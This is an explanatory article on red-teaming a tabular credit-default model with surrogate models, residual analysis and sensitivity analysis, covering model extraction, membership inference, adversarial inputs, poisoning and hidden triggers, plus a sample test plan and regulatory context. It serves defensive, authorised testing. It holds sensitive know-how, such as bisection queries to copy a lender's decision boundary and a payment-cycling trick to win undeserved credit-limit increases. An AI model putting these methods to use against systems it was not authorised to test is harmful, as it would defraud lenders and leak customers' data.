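# Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning models with surrogate models, residual analysis and sensitivity analysis

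## Surrogates, residuals, sensitivity and the vulnerabilities they can reveal

Data scientists use surrogate models, residual analysis and sensitivity analysis to debug machine learning models. A surrogate model copies another model's answers, residual analysis studies a model's errors, and sensitivity analysis tracks how predictions change when inputs change. Security testers can use the same techniques to look for vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a property of a model or its interface that could lead to a harmful prediction or an information leak, either because someone exploits it or because ordinary inputs trigger it. Testers often do this in a red-team exercise, in which people act as attackers, with permission, against their own organisation's system. They look for weaknesses in the deployed model, which is the trained model in use.

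Developers usually judge a model by its score on test data, past cases that they held back from training. For a model that predicts loan default, the usual score is the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of defaulters the model correctly flags against the share of good customers it wrongly flags, as the cutoff for refusing a loan changes. The AUC is also the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen customer who did not default. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

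A tester learns little about security from this number because it averages over cases nobody chose, while an attacker can choose the case, try many, and needs only one that works. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) describes an attack on models that use tabular data, including models for credit-card approval. It succeeded in more than 95% of attempts against both older and newer kinds of model. A score measured under attack covers only the attacks the tester tried. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) attacked models of peer-to-peer loans by altering only the inputs that applicants can change themselves. Training a model on examples of one calculated attack protected it well against that attack and its close relatives, but only weakly against random noise in the inputs, so a lender who tested only with calculated attacks of this kind would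 think the model safer than it is.

### The three tools

Suppose a tester sends 5,000 made-up applications to a lender's model and records whether it accepts or refuses each one. The tester then trains a small decision tree to predict those decisions, rather than who would have repaid. That tree is a surrogate model. It might refuse nearly everyone with a recent late payment and accept nearly everyone else, which gives the tester a simple rule to try on the lender's model. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls the original model the "teacher" and describes the surrogate as a readable approximation that a user can reason with directly instead of querying the teacher. A surrogate can approximate the model across the whole input space (global) or only around a single input (local).

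A surrogate's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it agrees with the deployed model, whether or not either is right. If the deployed model classifies 80 of 100 customers correctly and the surrogate gives the same 100 answers, the surrogate's fidelity is 100% and its accuracy is 80%. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a surrogate can be faithful to an inaccurate model, and can be usefully accurate without reproducing the exact boundary between the model's yes and no answers.

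Residual analysis compares a model's predictions with the true outcomes. A residual is the gap between the two in one case. If a model puts a customer's probability of default at 5% and the customer defaults, the simplest residual is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. One such miss may be bad luck, but forty among customers who all joined through the same broker would form an error slice, a describable group of cases on which the model errs more than it does overall. The tester would then want to find out what that broker was doing.

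In sensitivity analysis, the tester changes a model's inputs and records how its predictions change. For example, suppose a model predicts a 60% risk of default for a customer who is two months behind on payments. The tester changes one field to show the latest payment as on time, leaves the others alone, and runs the model again. If the predicted risk is now 20%, changing that one field lowered it by 40 percentage points, so it matters who can edit the field. The tester doesn't need to know true outcomes, because the test compares two predictions.

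Whatever a tool turns up is only a lead, a suspicious pattern that the tester has not yet reproduced on the deployed system.

### Where the idea comes from

In 2019, Patrick Hall, a data scientist at the software company H2O.ai, proposed using these debugging tools for security in *Proposals for model vulnerability and security*, an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly. Hall listed six attacks on ordinary predictive models and suggested defences against each. The article describes using the tools in white-hat exercises, where an organisation attacks its own model to find weaknesses, and in forensic work, where it searches for traces of past or ongoing attacks. The exercises can also help the forensic work, because a tester who has found which values cause large swings in predictions can screen new applications for those values. Hall presented the piece as brainstorming, disclaimed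 any expertise in security and reported no trials, so the article is a good guide to what to try but does not show how often its suggestions work.

In December 2019, *Why you should care about debugging machine learning models* (Hall and Burt, 2019) presented model debugging as a distinct practice that borrows from software testing and from how banks manage model risk. Andrew Burt is a lawyer, and they wrote for risk and compliance staff as much as for programmers. Their four main ways to find bugs were sensitivity analysis, residual analysis, comparison with a simple trusted "benchmark" model, and security audits. They also advised organisations that already ran red-team audits to include known attacks on machine learning.

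Hall, Curtis and Pandey's *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications* includes a chapter, *Red-Teaming XGBoost*, in which readers attack a model of their own, first as outsiders with access to its predictions and then as insiders who can tamper with how the organisation builds it.

### The attacks

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out the now-standard vocabulary in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They classify attacks partly by what the attacker controls: the inputs, the training data, the model itself, or only the ability to send queries and read the replies.

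An adversarial example is an input constructed to obtain a wrong or undeserved prediction. In an image, the change may be too small for a person to notice. In a loan application, it matters more that the input is feasible, meaning that it could exist and that the attacker could get the system to accept it. Real attackers often use no advanced mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. This kind of trial and error is a form of sensitivity analysis, which is why Hall recommends that the model's owner do it first.

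Impersonation also involves false inputs, but the attacker copies the details of a kind of person the model already favours. Hall's example is a casino that gives free rooms to big spenders. A cheat learns how big spenders appear in the data and fills in the form to match. A filter for strange inputs may well miss this application because it resembles a real customer's. Hall suggests counting near-identical applications instead.

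Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour by querying it, which amounts to training a surrogate without permission. The main constraint is the query budget, the number of predictions a tester or attacker may request. Extraction is often a step towards another attack, which the attacker can practise on the copy in private. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers evaded the email filter of the security company Proofpoint by training an imitation model and using what they learned from it against the real one. A tester who trains a surrogate under the same query budget as an attacker can estimate how much an outsider could learn.

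In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. For a model of bankruptcy or disease, confirming this may itself breach the person's privacy. Hall describes a two-layer version in which the attacker trains surrogates on the deployed model's outputs, trains another classifier to distinguish the records used to train the surrogates from those that were not, and then applies that classifier to the person's record. A simpler method, which Vassilev and colleagues count among the most efficient, needs only a threshold. If the model's error on a record, which is a residual, is smaller than its average error on training records, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data. A tester who finds much smaller residuals on the training data than on new data therefore has reason to check for a privacy vulnerability,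 as well as a sign that the model has memorised too much.

Data poisoning happens during training. Someone with access to the training data changes it, for instance by relabelling past cases so that the model learns to grant large loans to people like themselves. Hall notes that many employees, consultants and contractors have such access with little oversight, and recommends looking for odd patterns in the residuals for those people. However, the false labels on the poisoned records agree with the model's predictions, so the residuals look normal. The tester therefore needs outcomes from a source that the attacker could not alter.

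A hidden trigger is a rare combination of input values that produces a prediction of the attacker's choosing. Hall calls this a watermark attack and imagines an insider adding a rule to the scoring code that applies when an applicant's age is 0 and the years at the current address are 99. Vassilev and colleagues call it a backdoor and describe planting one through poisoned training data. Surrogate models, residual analysis and sensitivity analysis are weak at finding these triggers. If age and years at address can each take 100 values, a tester who draws them at random hits the pair once in 10,000 queries on average, and a third such field would make it once in a million. Hall's list of defences against this attack includes version control for the code, rules that reject impossible values, and detectors for unusual inputs, but none of the three debugging tools.

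### The running example

The worked example uses the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016), which covers 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan in 2005. The 23 inputs are the credit limit, sex, education, marital status, age, and six months each of repayment status, bill amounts and payments made. The model predicts whether a customer defaults the following month, as 22.1% did. A model that predicted "no default" for everyone would be right 77.9% of the time but have an AUC of 0.5, which is one reason lenders prefer AUC to accuracy.

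Of all the inputs, PAY_0 has the strongest correlation with default, at 0.32. It holds the customer's latest repayment status, for September 2005. (August's status is PAY_2; there is no PAY_1.) According to the documentation, −1 means paid on time, 1 means one month late, 2 means two months late, and so on up to 9 for nine months or more. The data also contain −2 and 0, which are not explained in the documentation, and at least a quarter of customers have a 0. Anyone who tests the model by changing PAY_0 from 2 to 0 therefore has to decide what that change means for a real customer.

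Hall (2019) trained the main model, a gradient-boosted tree model, on these data in a notebook. The software builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it, and adds up their outputs. Hall used 20,946 customers for training and 9,054 for testing, and the test AUC was 0.781. This is probably slightly too high, because Hall also used the test customers to decide when to stop adding trees.

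The model has monotonic constraints, so when one input rises and the others stay fixed, the predicted risk can only rise or only fall, depending on the input. Hall set each direction from the sign of the input's correlation with default. For example, more months late can only raise the predicted risk, and a higher credit limit can only lower it. Some of these correlations are very weak. A larger bill can only lower the predicted risk, even though the correlations between bill amounts and default are no stronger than −0.02. The constraints prevent odd reversals and make the model easier to explain, but they don't limit how sharply a prediction can jump. They also help an attacker who knows them, because increasing a recorded payment without changing anything else can never raise the predicted risk.

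This is the constrained model. Hall (2019) retrained it in *Residual analysis for model debugging* with the same data and constraints and a fixed 62 trees, so figures from the two notebooks can differ slightly. In *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019) trained a separate model on the same customers without monotonic constraints. The errors of that unconstrained model, discussed later, are not evidence about the constrained one.

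Both models come with feature attributions, which divide a single prediction among the inputs that produced it. SHAP does this with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. LIME instead uses a local surrogate, fitting a simple linear model to the deployed model's predictions around one case and using the coefficients as the explanation. Such explanations help testers, but they can also help attackers. Hall and colleagues cite research in which releasing explanations alongside predictions made it easier to compromise the training data.

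The table sets out how the tools divide the work.

| Tool | What the tester wants to know | What the tester needs | Attacks it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate model | Which simple rules reproduce the model's answers, and how cheaply could an outsider copy them? | Inputs to send, the replies, and a query budget | Model extraction; membership inference; adversarial examples and impersonation rehearsed on the copy |
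| Residual analysis | Where is the model wrong, and what do those cases share? | Predictions and trustworthy true outcomes | Data poisoning; membership inference, if errors on training data are much smaller |
| Sensitivity analysis | Which changes to the inputs move the prediction most? | Permission to query altered inputs; no true outcomes | Adversarial examples; impersonation; hidden triggers only by luck |

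## Deciding what the testers may see, query and count as a failure

A tester who can read the credit model's code will find different weaknesses from one who sees only approvals and refusals, so readers need to know what access the tester had to interpret the results. Before testing starts, the organisation therefore decides which attacker goal and level of access to simulate, what data the testers receive, how many queries they may make, what result counts as a failure, and whether to test the live system or a copy.

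Suppose a bank uses the credit model to decide requests from card customers for a higher credit limit. The bank refuses a request when the predicted risk of default is 30% or more.

### The goal and the access to imitate

The NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al., 2025) sorts attackers' goals into availability breakdown (stopping the system from serving others), integrity violation (making it produce the predictions the attacker wants) and privacy compromise, which includes copying the model as well as learning about the people in its data. Surrogates, residuals and sensitivity analysis are of little use for testing availability, so a plan that relies on them will normally specify one of the other two goals.

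The goal should describe a specific trick, because "get a higher limit" is too vague to test. For example, a customer pays NT$20,000 (New Taiwan dollars) into the card account and withdraws it before the statement date. The recorded payment rises by that amount, while the debt stays about the same. Because of the model's monotonic constraints, the trick can only help the customer or have no effect, even if a withdrawal fee makes the bill slightly larger. The testers want to know how often it helps enough to get the customer a higher limit.

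Testers usually describe access as white-box, black-box or gray-box. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, and a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to send queries. Gray-box covers the range between. A common gray-box assumption is that the attacker knows the feature representation, meaning the form in which facts about a customer reach the model. NIST singles out finance as a field where this matters. An attacker who knows that the credit model uses six months of payments but not salary knows which figures are worth changing.

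"Black-box" is still too broad a label. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations and found the label applied to services that return very different information. One service might return only a decision, another might add a counterfactual (a similar application that would have received the opposite decision), and a third might return the gradient, which shows how steeply the prediction changes with each input. All three keep the model's parameters secret, but in one experiment on images of digits, an attacker needed 10 gradient queries to do what took 1,000 queries that returned only labels.

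Oksuz and colleagues therefore separate what the attacker knows about the model from what the interface discloses, and describe an attack setting in six parts:

T = ⟨G, K_M, O, A_E, K_D, Q⟩

G is the goal and the asset under attack, K_M is the attacker's knowledge of the model, and O is the prediction output, such as a decision or a probability. A_E is how the attacker obtains explanations, K_D is any other data and knowledge the attacker has, and Q is the query budget, including whether the attacker can choose each query after seeing the previous reply. Two attacks are comparable only if they match on the parts that matter to their goal.

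How much the bank's testers can learn depends heavily on what the interface returns. Suppose a change to the inputs lowers a customer's predicted risk from 60% to 45%. An interface that returns only approve or deny gives "deny" both times, so the change appears to do nothing, while one that returns probabilities shows a fall of 15 percentage points. An approve-or-deny reply carries at most one bit of information, while a probability rounded to a whole percentage can take 101 values and carries up to log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. A SHAP explanation adds 23 numbers, one for each input. These values add up to the difference between one prediction and the average prediction, so if an interface hid the probability but returned every SHAP value, anyone who knew the average could calculate the probability.

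Decisions alone still help an attacker. Suppose the model refuses a request when the latest payment is zero and approves it when the payment is NT$100,000. The constraints guarantee that the decision changes only once between those amounts. The attacker can find where it changes to within NT$100 in ten queries by testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time.

Explanations can also reach an attacker without coming from the interface. Oksuz and colleagues found five routes:

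- The service returns the explanation with its reply.
- The attacker works it out from predictions, for instance by running LIME or training a surrogate. Switching off the bank's own explanations doesn't stop this.
- An explanation written for somebody else leaks, or that person shares it.
- An insider has access to the model or its training process.
- The organisation publishes a global surrogate, which it can't take back.

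It is easy to overlook the risk that an attacker obtains an explanation meant for someone else. Oksuz and colleagues report that Toma and Kikuchi proved an attacker can reconstruct a customer's inputs without error from the exact Shapley values of a linear regression. For other kinds of model, the reconstruction is approximate and varies with the method. A bank that sends customers detailed explanations should still treat those explanations as personal data. Its test plan should name who sends the query, whose record it concerns and who the attacker is, since these may be three different people.

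### The data and the query budget

Surrogate models and sensitivity analysis both require queries to the model being tested. Sensitivity analysis also needs someone who knows which altered inputs are valid, including which fields have to change together. Residual analysis needs true outcomes but can run on stored predictions.

| What the tester has | Surrogate model | Residual analysis | Sensitivity analysis |
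|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or deny | Copies decisions, with little sign of how close each case was | Needs outcomes from elsewhere | Shows only changes that cross the cutoff |
| Predicted risk | Copies the risks too | Needs outcomes from elsewhere | Shows smaller changes, down to the rounding |
| Predicted risk and explanations | Can use explanations to choose queries or as extra training targets | Needs outcomes from elsewhere | Can start with the inputs that the explanations rank highest |
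| Stored predictions and outcomes, no new queries | Can use only the stored cases | Works | Doesn't work |
| The model, its training data and outcomes | Works, though testers can also read the model directly | Works, and can compare training data with new data | Works, within the available computing time |

Outsiders rarely have data on outcomes. The bank in the example has it even for customers it refused, because they keep their cards and the bank later learns whether they defaulted. A lender that turns away new applicants never learns whether they would have defaulted, so it can compute residuals only for the people it accepted.

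*Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023), a red-team method from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, rates how important each resource is to each part of an assessment. It rates training and evaluation data "critical" for both measuring performance and testing attacks. The trained model is also critical for testing attacks, while documentation is rated only "medium". By this standard, a test that imitates an outsider lacks most of what it needs, and some researchers argue that query access alone is too little for a rigorous audit. The practical answer is to run the exercise twice, first with an outsider's access to estimate what an attacker could do, then with the owner's access to look for weaknesses the first team would miss. Under the Sandia method, the team also records anything it couldn't assess because it lacked a resource.

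The query budget for the outsiders' run should be based on the attacker's circumstances. If a dishonest broker controls 20 accounts and each can make one request a week for 12 weeks, the budget is 20 × 12 = 240 queries. Oksuz and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread queries over many identities, so a limit on each account doesn't cap the total.

The plan also has to define what counts as a query. To explain one prediction, LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the application. At 5,000 copies per explanation, an attacker who sends 240 requests receives replies that summarize 1.2 million evaluations inside the bank. Oksuz and colleagues recommend reporting the number of outside requests, the size and precision of each reply, the number of alternative explanations it contains and, where possible, the number of internal evaluations.

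They also give a way to measure how much explanations help an attacker:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M is the attack's success on some measure, A is the attack, o the prediction, e the explanation, K the attacker's other knowledge and Q the budget. If a surrogate trained on 240 replies reaches 84% fidelity without explanations and 91% with them, Δ is 7 percentage points. Δ isolates the effect of the explanations only if everything else stays the same. In many published studies the query strategy or the training method also changed, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain came from the explanations.

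### The failure criterion and the system to test

The team should decide what counts as a failure before seeing any results. Otherwise a tester can present any odd chart as a finding, and the model's owner can dismiss any finding.

A criterion for attacks has to separate undeserved approvals from deserved ones. The model is working properly when it raises the limit of a customer who has cleared a debt, but not when it raises the limit of one who has moved the same NT$20,000 in and out of the account. The criterion also needs a limit on the attacker's costs, because a trick that costs more than it gains is no threat. NIST doesn't recommend how much risk to tolerate, so the bank must decide. If each undeserved increase could lose the bank NT$50,000, a broker with 20 accounts could cost it NT$1 million.

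*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) separates adversarial from non-adversarial causes of unintended changes in a model's output, and this exercise covers both. The credit model may have a non-adversarial failure that a plan counting only attacks would miss. A higher credit limit can only lower the predicted risk, so each increase the bank grants may make the next one easier to get, even if the customer's finances haven't improved.

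The last decision is where to test. Thousands of invented requests on a live system could set off fraud alerts, end up in customers' records and enter the next set of training data. Under the Sandia method, testers should use the real data and operating environment where possible, but a containerised copy, which packages the software with everything it needs to run, is suggested so that they can alter the code without damaging the production system. A copy may lack the identity checks, rounding or manual rules that surround the live model. The team should therefore check that the model behaves the same alone as within the full system, and use a few authorised live requests to confirm its findings.

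### An illustrative plan for the credit model

The customer counts below come from Hall's notebook. Every other figure is invented for illustration.

| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Asset and goal | Decisions on higher credit limits. The attacker wants a refused request approved by paying in up to NT$20,000 and drawing it out again |
| Attacker | A broker with 20 genuine accounts, who sends requests in the account holders' names |
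| Knowledge of the model | What the 23 inputs mean, but not the trees or the training data |
| Replies | Run A: approve or deny. Run B: predicted risk to the nearest percent, with SHAP values. Run C: full access for the bank's own testers |
| Data | Runs A and B: the histories of the 20 accounts. Run C: 20,946 training customers and 9,054 test customers, with outcomes |
| Query budget | Runs A and B: 240 requests each. Run C: 50,000 model evaluations, of which 20,000 are for surrogates, 5,000 for checking their fidelity, 9,054 for residuals, 15,000 for sensitivity analysis and 946 for repeating leads |
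| Failure: attack | Take 500 test customers who defaulted and whom the model refused. The trick gets at least 5 of them approved. Fewer than 5 is a finding to record |
| Failure: errors | In a describable group with at least 50 defaulters, the model approves a share of them at least 20 percentage points above its overall share. The result must hold in both halves of the test data |
| Failure: copying | A surrogate from run A or B agrees with the model's decision on at least 90% of 5,000 new requests |
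| System | A containerised copy, after its answers match the live system's on 200 past requests. Then at most 10 live requests from staff accounts, with the fraud team informed |
| Outside the test | Data poisoning and hidden triggers |

The 15,000 evaluations for sensitivity analysis allow 30 altered versions of each of the 500 refused customers. The threshold for errors allows for chance. With 50 defaulters, the standard error of a share is at most about 7 percentage points, so a gap of 20 points is unlikely to be luck in any one group. Testers who search hundreds of groups will still find some gaps that large by luck, so they need the second half of the data to check them.

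### What official frameworks ask for

No official framework provides a plan like this. The current edition of NIST's taxonomy, from March 2025, is a shared vocabulary with no legal force, and it does not cover ordinary inaccuracy.

The main document for American banks is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. Three federal banking agencies issued it on 17 April 2026 to replace the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but its principles cover other AI models, including a gradient-boosted credit model. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor model risk management.

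SR 26-2 describes something close to residual analysis. Under "outcomes analysis", banks compare a model's outputs with what really happened, using methods such as back-testing (checking past predictions against later events) and outlier analysis. The guidance never uses the term "sensitivity analysis". The closest practices it mentions are comparing alternative assumptions during testing, interpretability measures and benchmarking against other models. It also doesn't discuss attackers, so a bank could follow all of it without running any adversarial tests.

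The new guidance, SR 26-2, is also looser than the old. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) called for a review of each model at least once a year, and for a clearly written, agreed scope of work whenever a bank used outside help. SR 26-2 drops the annual minimum. It recommends proper oversight and clearly defined roles for outside help, but doesn't mention a written scope of work. For a red-team exercise, the older wording is still better practice. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three agencies, also withdrew that agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models and announced plans to request information on banks' use of AI.

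The EU's AI Act, which will be binding, classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 15 sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, and it covers both of the bank's concerns. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and paragraph 5 requires resilience against attackers. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

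These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit models and other stand-alone high-risk systems, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms. The earlier date was 2 August 2026, according to the trade association Leaseurope. A private bank's model already in service before the new date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Article 15 doesn't set a pass mark or specify a test. Technical standards should eventually supply some of that detail, but they are late, which is one of the regulation's stated reasons for the delay. Until they are available, a bank has to choose and defend its own figures.

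## Training a surrogate model on the deployed model's answers

Training a surrogate follows the same steps whether the tester has an outsider's 240 requests or the much larger budget of the bank's own testers:

1. Choose some starting inputs, such as real customers' records.
2. Send them to the deployed model and save the replies.
3. Use the replies to choose further inputs, and query those too.
4. Fit a surrogate to all the inputs and replies so far.
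5. Measure its fidelity on inputs held back from its training.
6. Stop if fidelity has levelled off or the budget has run out. Otherwise go back to step 3.

Researchers first copied models in this way to explain them. In 1996, Craven and Shavlik published a method for extracting decision trees from trained neural networks. In 2016, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues treated copying as an attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They set up models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, which sold predictions online, and copied them using only queries. One was a decision tree with 26 leaves (end points), trained on German credit data, which they recovered exactly with 1,150 queries.

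*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three goals an attacker might have. A copy with high task accuracy performs the original's task well, one with high fidelity gives the same answers as the original on the inputs of interest, and a functionally equivalent copy gives the same answers on every possible input. For a security test, fidelity matters more than accuracy, because a copy that corrects the model's mistakes lacks the weaknesses the tester is looking for.

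### Choosing the starting inputs

Real records are usually the best inputs to start with. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, copied a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. With images of real digits, 1,000 queries produced a copy that was 95% accurate. With random noise, 10,000 queries produced a copy that was only 71% accurate. For a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of object, a copy made with 10,000 random queries was 11% accurate, barely better than guessing.

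Most random credit records would describe customers who couldn't exist, such as someone who is nine months late in September but was on time in August. Sending these records to the model uses up the query budget on parts of the model that no customer reaches. A small number of them is still useful because they can reveal behaviour that the real records never trigger, and an outsider without any data may have nothing else to send.

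The starting inputs should also cover every answer the model can give. In experiments on tabular data in *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), fidelity fell by an average of 20 percentage points when the attacker had starting examples from only 6 of 17 types of crop, or 4 of 10 handwritten digits. The credit model has only two answers, but a broker whose 20 accounts all get approved would have no example of a refusal and would have to create one, perhaps by paying late on purpose.

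### Learning from decisions or probabilities

Probabilities can make some models very easy to copy. A logistic regression predicts a probability p from d inputs using a weighted sum:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d

An attacker who knows the inputs and sees p can calculate the left side, so each reply gives one linear equation. There are d + 1 unknowns (the weights and β), so d + 1 suitable queries recover the whole model. For a logistic regression on the 23 credit inputs, entered as plain numbers, this would take 24 queries. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 on average for the two-class models they tested. When the models returned only decisions, without probabilities, their most efficient method took 827 queries on average, about 20 times as many, to produce copies that agreed with the originals on more than 99% of inputs.

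Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to two or three decimal places weakened the attack on logistic models with several classes, but it still did far better than an attack using decisions alone. The bank's run B returns risks to the nearest percent, which is equivalent to rounding probabilities to two decimal places.

This algebra doesn't work on decision trees, whose predictions stay constant and then jump when an input crosses a threshold. Instead, Tramèr and colleagues used the exact confidence value to identify each leaf. They varied one input at a time and recovered the thresholds by noting where that value changed. The credit model is harder to copy this way because it adds up the outputs of many trees. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that models combining many trees would resist copying better, but didn't test any. The practical approach for the credit model is to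 train a surrogate on examples and measure how closely its answers match the credit model's.

### Choosing further inputs

Tramèr and colleagues compared three ways to choose queries when the model returns only decisions:

- **Uniform:** draw every input at random from its range.
- **Line search:** look for points close to the decision boundary, where the answer changes.
- **Adaptive:** fit a surrogate, query the points it is least certain about, refit and repeat.

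On two-class linear models, line search and adaptive queries, which both seek the decision boundary, beat uniform queries, and adaptive queries did best. With more than two classes, line search was no better than uniform queries, possibly because the attacker had to divide the budget among several boundaries. On neural networks, neither line search nor adaptive queries did much better than uniform queries, and reaching 99% agreement took an average of 108,200 queries.

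Boundary search by bisection starts with one approved and one refused customer. Suppose they differ only in credit limit and latest payment: the refused customer has a limit of NT$50,000 and paid nothing, while the approved customer has a limit of NT$306,000 and paid NT$25,600. The tester queries the model about an imaginary customer halfway along the line between them, keeps the half where the decision changes, and repeats. The replies below are invented.

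| Query | Credit limit (NT$) | Latest payment (NT$) | Reply | Remaining gap in payment (NT$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 178,000 | 12,800 | Approve | 12,800 |
| 2 | 114,000 | 6,400 | Refuse | 6,400 |
| 3 | 146,000 | 9,600 | Refuse | 3,200 |
| 4 | 162,000 | 11,200 | Approve | 1,600 |
| 5 | 154,000 | 10,400 | Refuse | 800 |
| 6 | 158,000 | 10,800 | Approve | 400 |
| 7 | 156,000 | 10,600 | Approve | 200 |
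| 8 | 155,000 | 10,500 | Approve | 100 |

Each query halves the gap, so eight queries narrow it by a factor of 2⁸ = 256. The tester then has a refused customer and an approved customer whose limits differ by NT$1,000 and whose payments differ by NT$100, and can add all eight replies to the surrogate's training data.

Here the model's constraints guarantee that the decision changes only once along the line, because the approved customer has both the higher limit and the larger payment. If the approved customer looked better on some inputs and worse on others, the decision could change several times, and the search would find only one of the changes. The tester should copy coded values such as marital status from one customer or the other, because there is no customer halfway between "married" and "single".

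The bank's testers can try invented customers like these on the containerised copy, but a broker can't set an account's credit limit. Searching over payments alone would still take at least eight weeks for each account, because the broker has to see each weekly reply before choosing the next payment.

It makes sense to combine boundary search with other methods, because using the whole query budget on it would leave large areas unexplored. The CUTPURSE attack limits boundary search to ten pairs of records, with up to eight queries for each pair. It uses at most another 15 queries on records chosen to be unlike those already in the pool. With a budget of 240 queries, that would leave at least 145 for the starting inputs and small changes to known records.

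The tester should also keep the classes balanced. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023), in *AUTOLYCUS*, suggest a quota for each class of about the budget divided by the number of classes, which would be 120 approvals and 120 refusals here. Otherwise, the training data may contain too few refusals for the surrogate to learn what causes them. But the quota also makes refusals more common in the training data than in practice, so the surrogate may predict them too often and the tester may need to reweight the examples.

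### Fitting a readable model or a close copy

Fitting a surrogate requires no further queries to the deployed model, so the testers can fit several kinds to the same answers. A decision tree with a maximum depth of four has at most 16 leaves, so a person can read all of it. It can't reproduce every detail of a model that adds up 62 trees. A second gradient-boosted model, ideally with the same monotonic constraints, should come closer, but it is no easier to read than the original. Testers need the decision tree to suggest simple rules and the boosted surrogate to test attacks before trying them on the deployed model.

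An outside attacker may not know what kind of model the bank uses. Tramèr and colleagues suggest trying several kinds and keeping the one that agrees best with the saved replies. The attacker can do this without extra queries by using cross-validation, which means splitting the replies into parts and holding back each part in turn for testing. But if testers pick the best of 20 surrogates, its score on the data used to pick it will be too high, so they should measure it again on fresh inputs.

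Perfect copies are rare, even in favourable conditions. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) reports a fidelity of at most 93.4%, even though the attacker had all the original training data and settings. Jagielski and colleagues argue that training on examples is poorly suited to exact copying. They also proved that copying some small neural networks exactly takes about pᵏ queries, where p is the number of values each input can take. Such a network can output zero except when k inputs take one particular combination of values. With two inputs of 100 values each, that is 10,000 queries, the same as for the hidden trigger involving age and years at an address. A surrogate could miss that trigger and still agree with the deployed model on 99.99% of inputs.

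### Measuring fidelity

For n held-back inputs, fidelity is

F = (1/n) Σ 1[s(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

where f is the deployed model, s is the surrogate, and 1[…] equals 1 if they make the same decision and 0 if they don't. To get the surrogate's accuracy, replace f(xᵢ) with the true outcome yᵢ.

A surrogate's fidelity and accuracy can differ widely. Suppose the deployed model chooses between two answers and is right 82% of the time, and the surrogate's fidelity is 90%. The models disagree on 10% of cases, and exactly one of them is right in each. If the deployed model is right in all of those cases, the surrogate's accuracy is 72%. If the surrogate is right in all of them, its accuracy is 92%, which is higher than the deployed model's.

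A high fidelity score can also be misleading. If a fraud model flags 3% of cases, a surrogate that never flags anything agrees with it 97% of the time, although it has learned nothing about which cases the model flags. Measuring agreement separately for each class reveals this, because the surrogate agrees on all of the unflagged cases and none of the flagged ones.

The bank's plan has the same weakness. It counts a surrogate as a successful copy if it agrees with the model on at least 90% of 5,000 new requests. If the model refused only 8% of them, a surrogate that approved everyone would pass with 92%. The criterion should require 90% agreement on approvals and on refusals separately. Measuring agreement on a rare outcome takes a large test set. If 3% of 5,000 cases are flagged, a measured agreement of 80% on those 150 cases has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A test set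 of 100 would contain about three flagged cases, too few to estimate agreement reliably.

When the model returns probabilities, the testers should also report the average gap between its predicted risks and the surrogate's. Risks of 29% and 31% are nearly the same but lead to opposite decisions, while 31% and 90% both lead to refusal. A surrogate that predicts 31% when the model predicts 90% will be a poor guide to how much a customer would have to change to get approved.

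Fidelity also depends on which inputs the testers check. Tramèr and colleagues measured it on realistic test records and on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole range of values. Their copy of a decision tree that predicted how people like their steak agreed with the original on 92% of the realistic records but only 86% of the uniform inputs. Their copy of a spam filter agreed with the original on 87% of real emails and 100% of uniform inputs, presumably because real emails cluster in small regions that random inputs rarely hit. With only one of the two tests, they would have missed a flaw in one of the copies.

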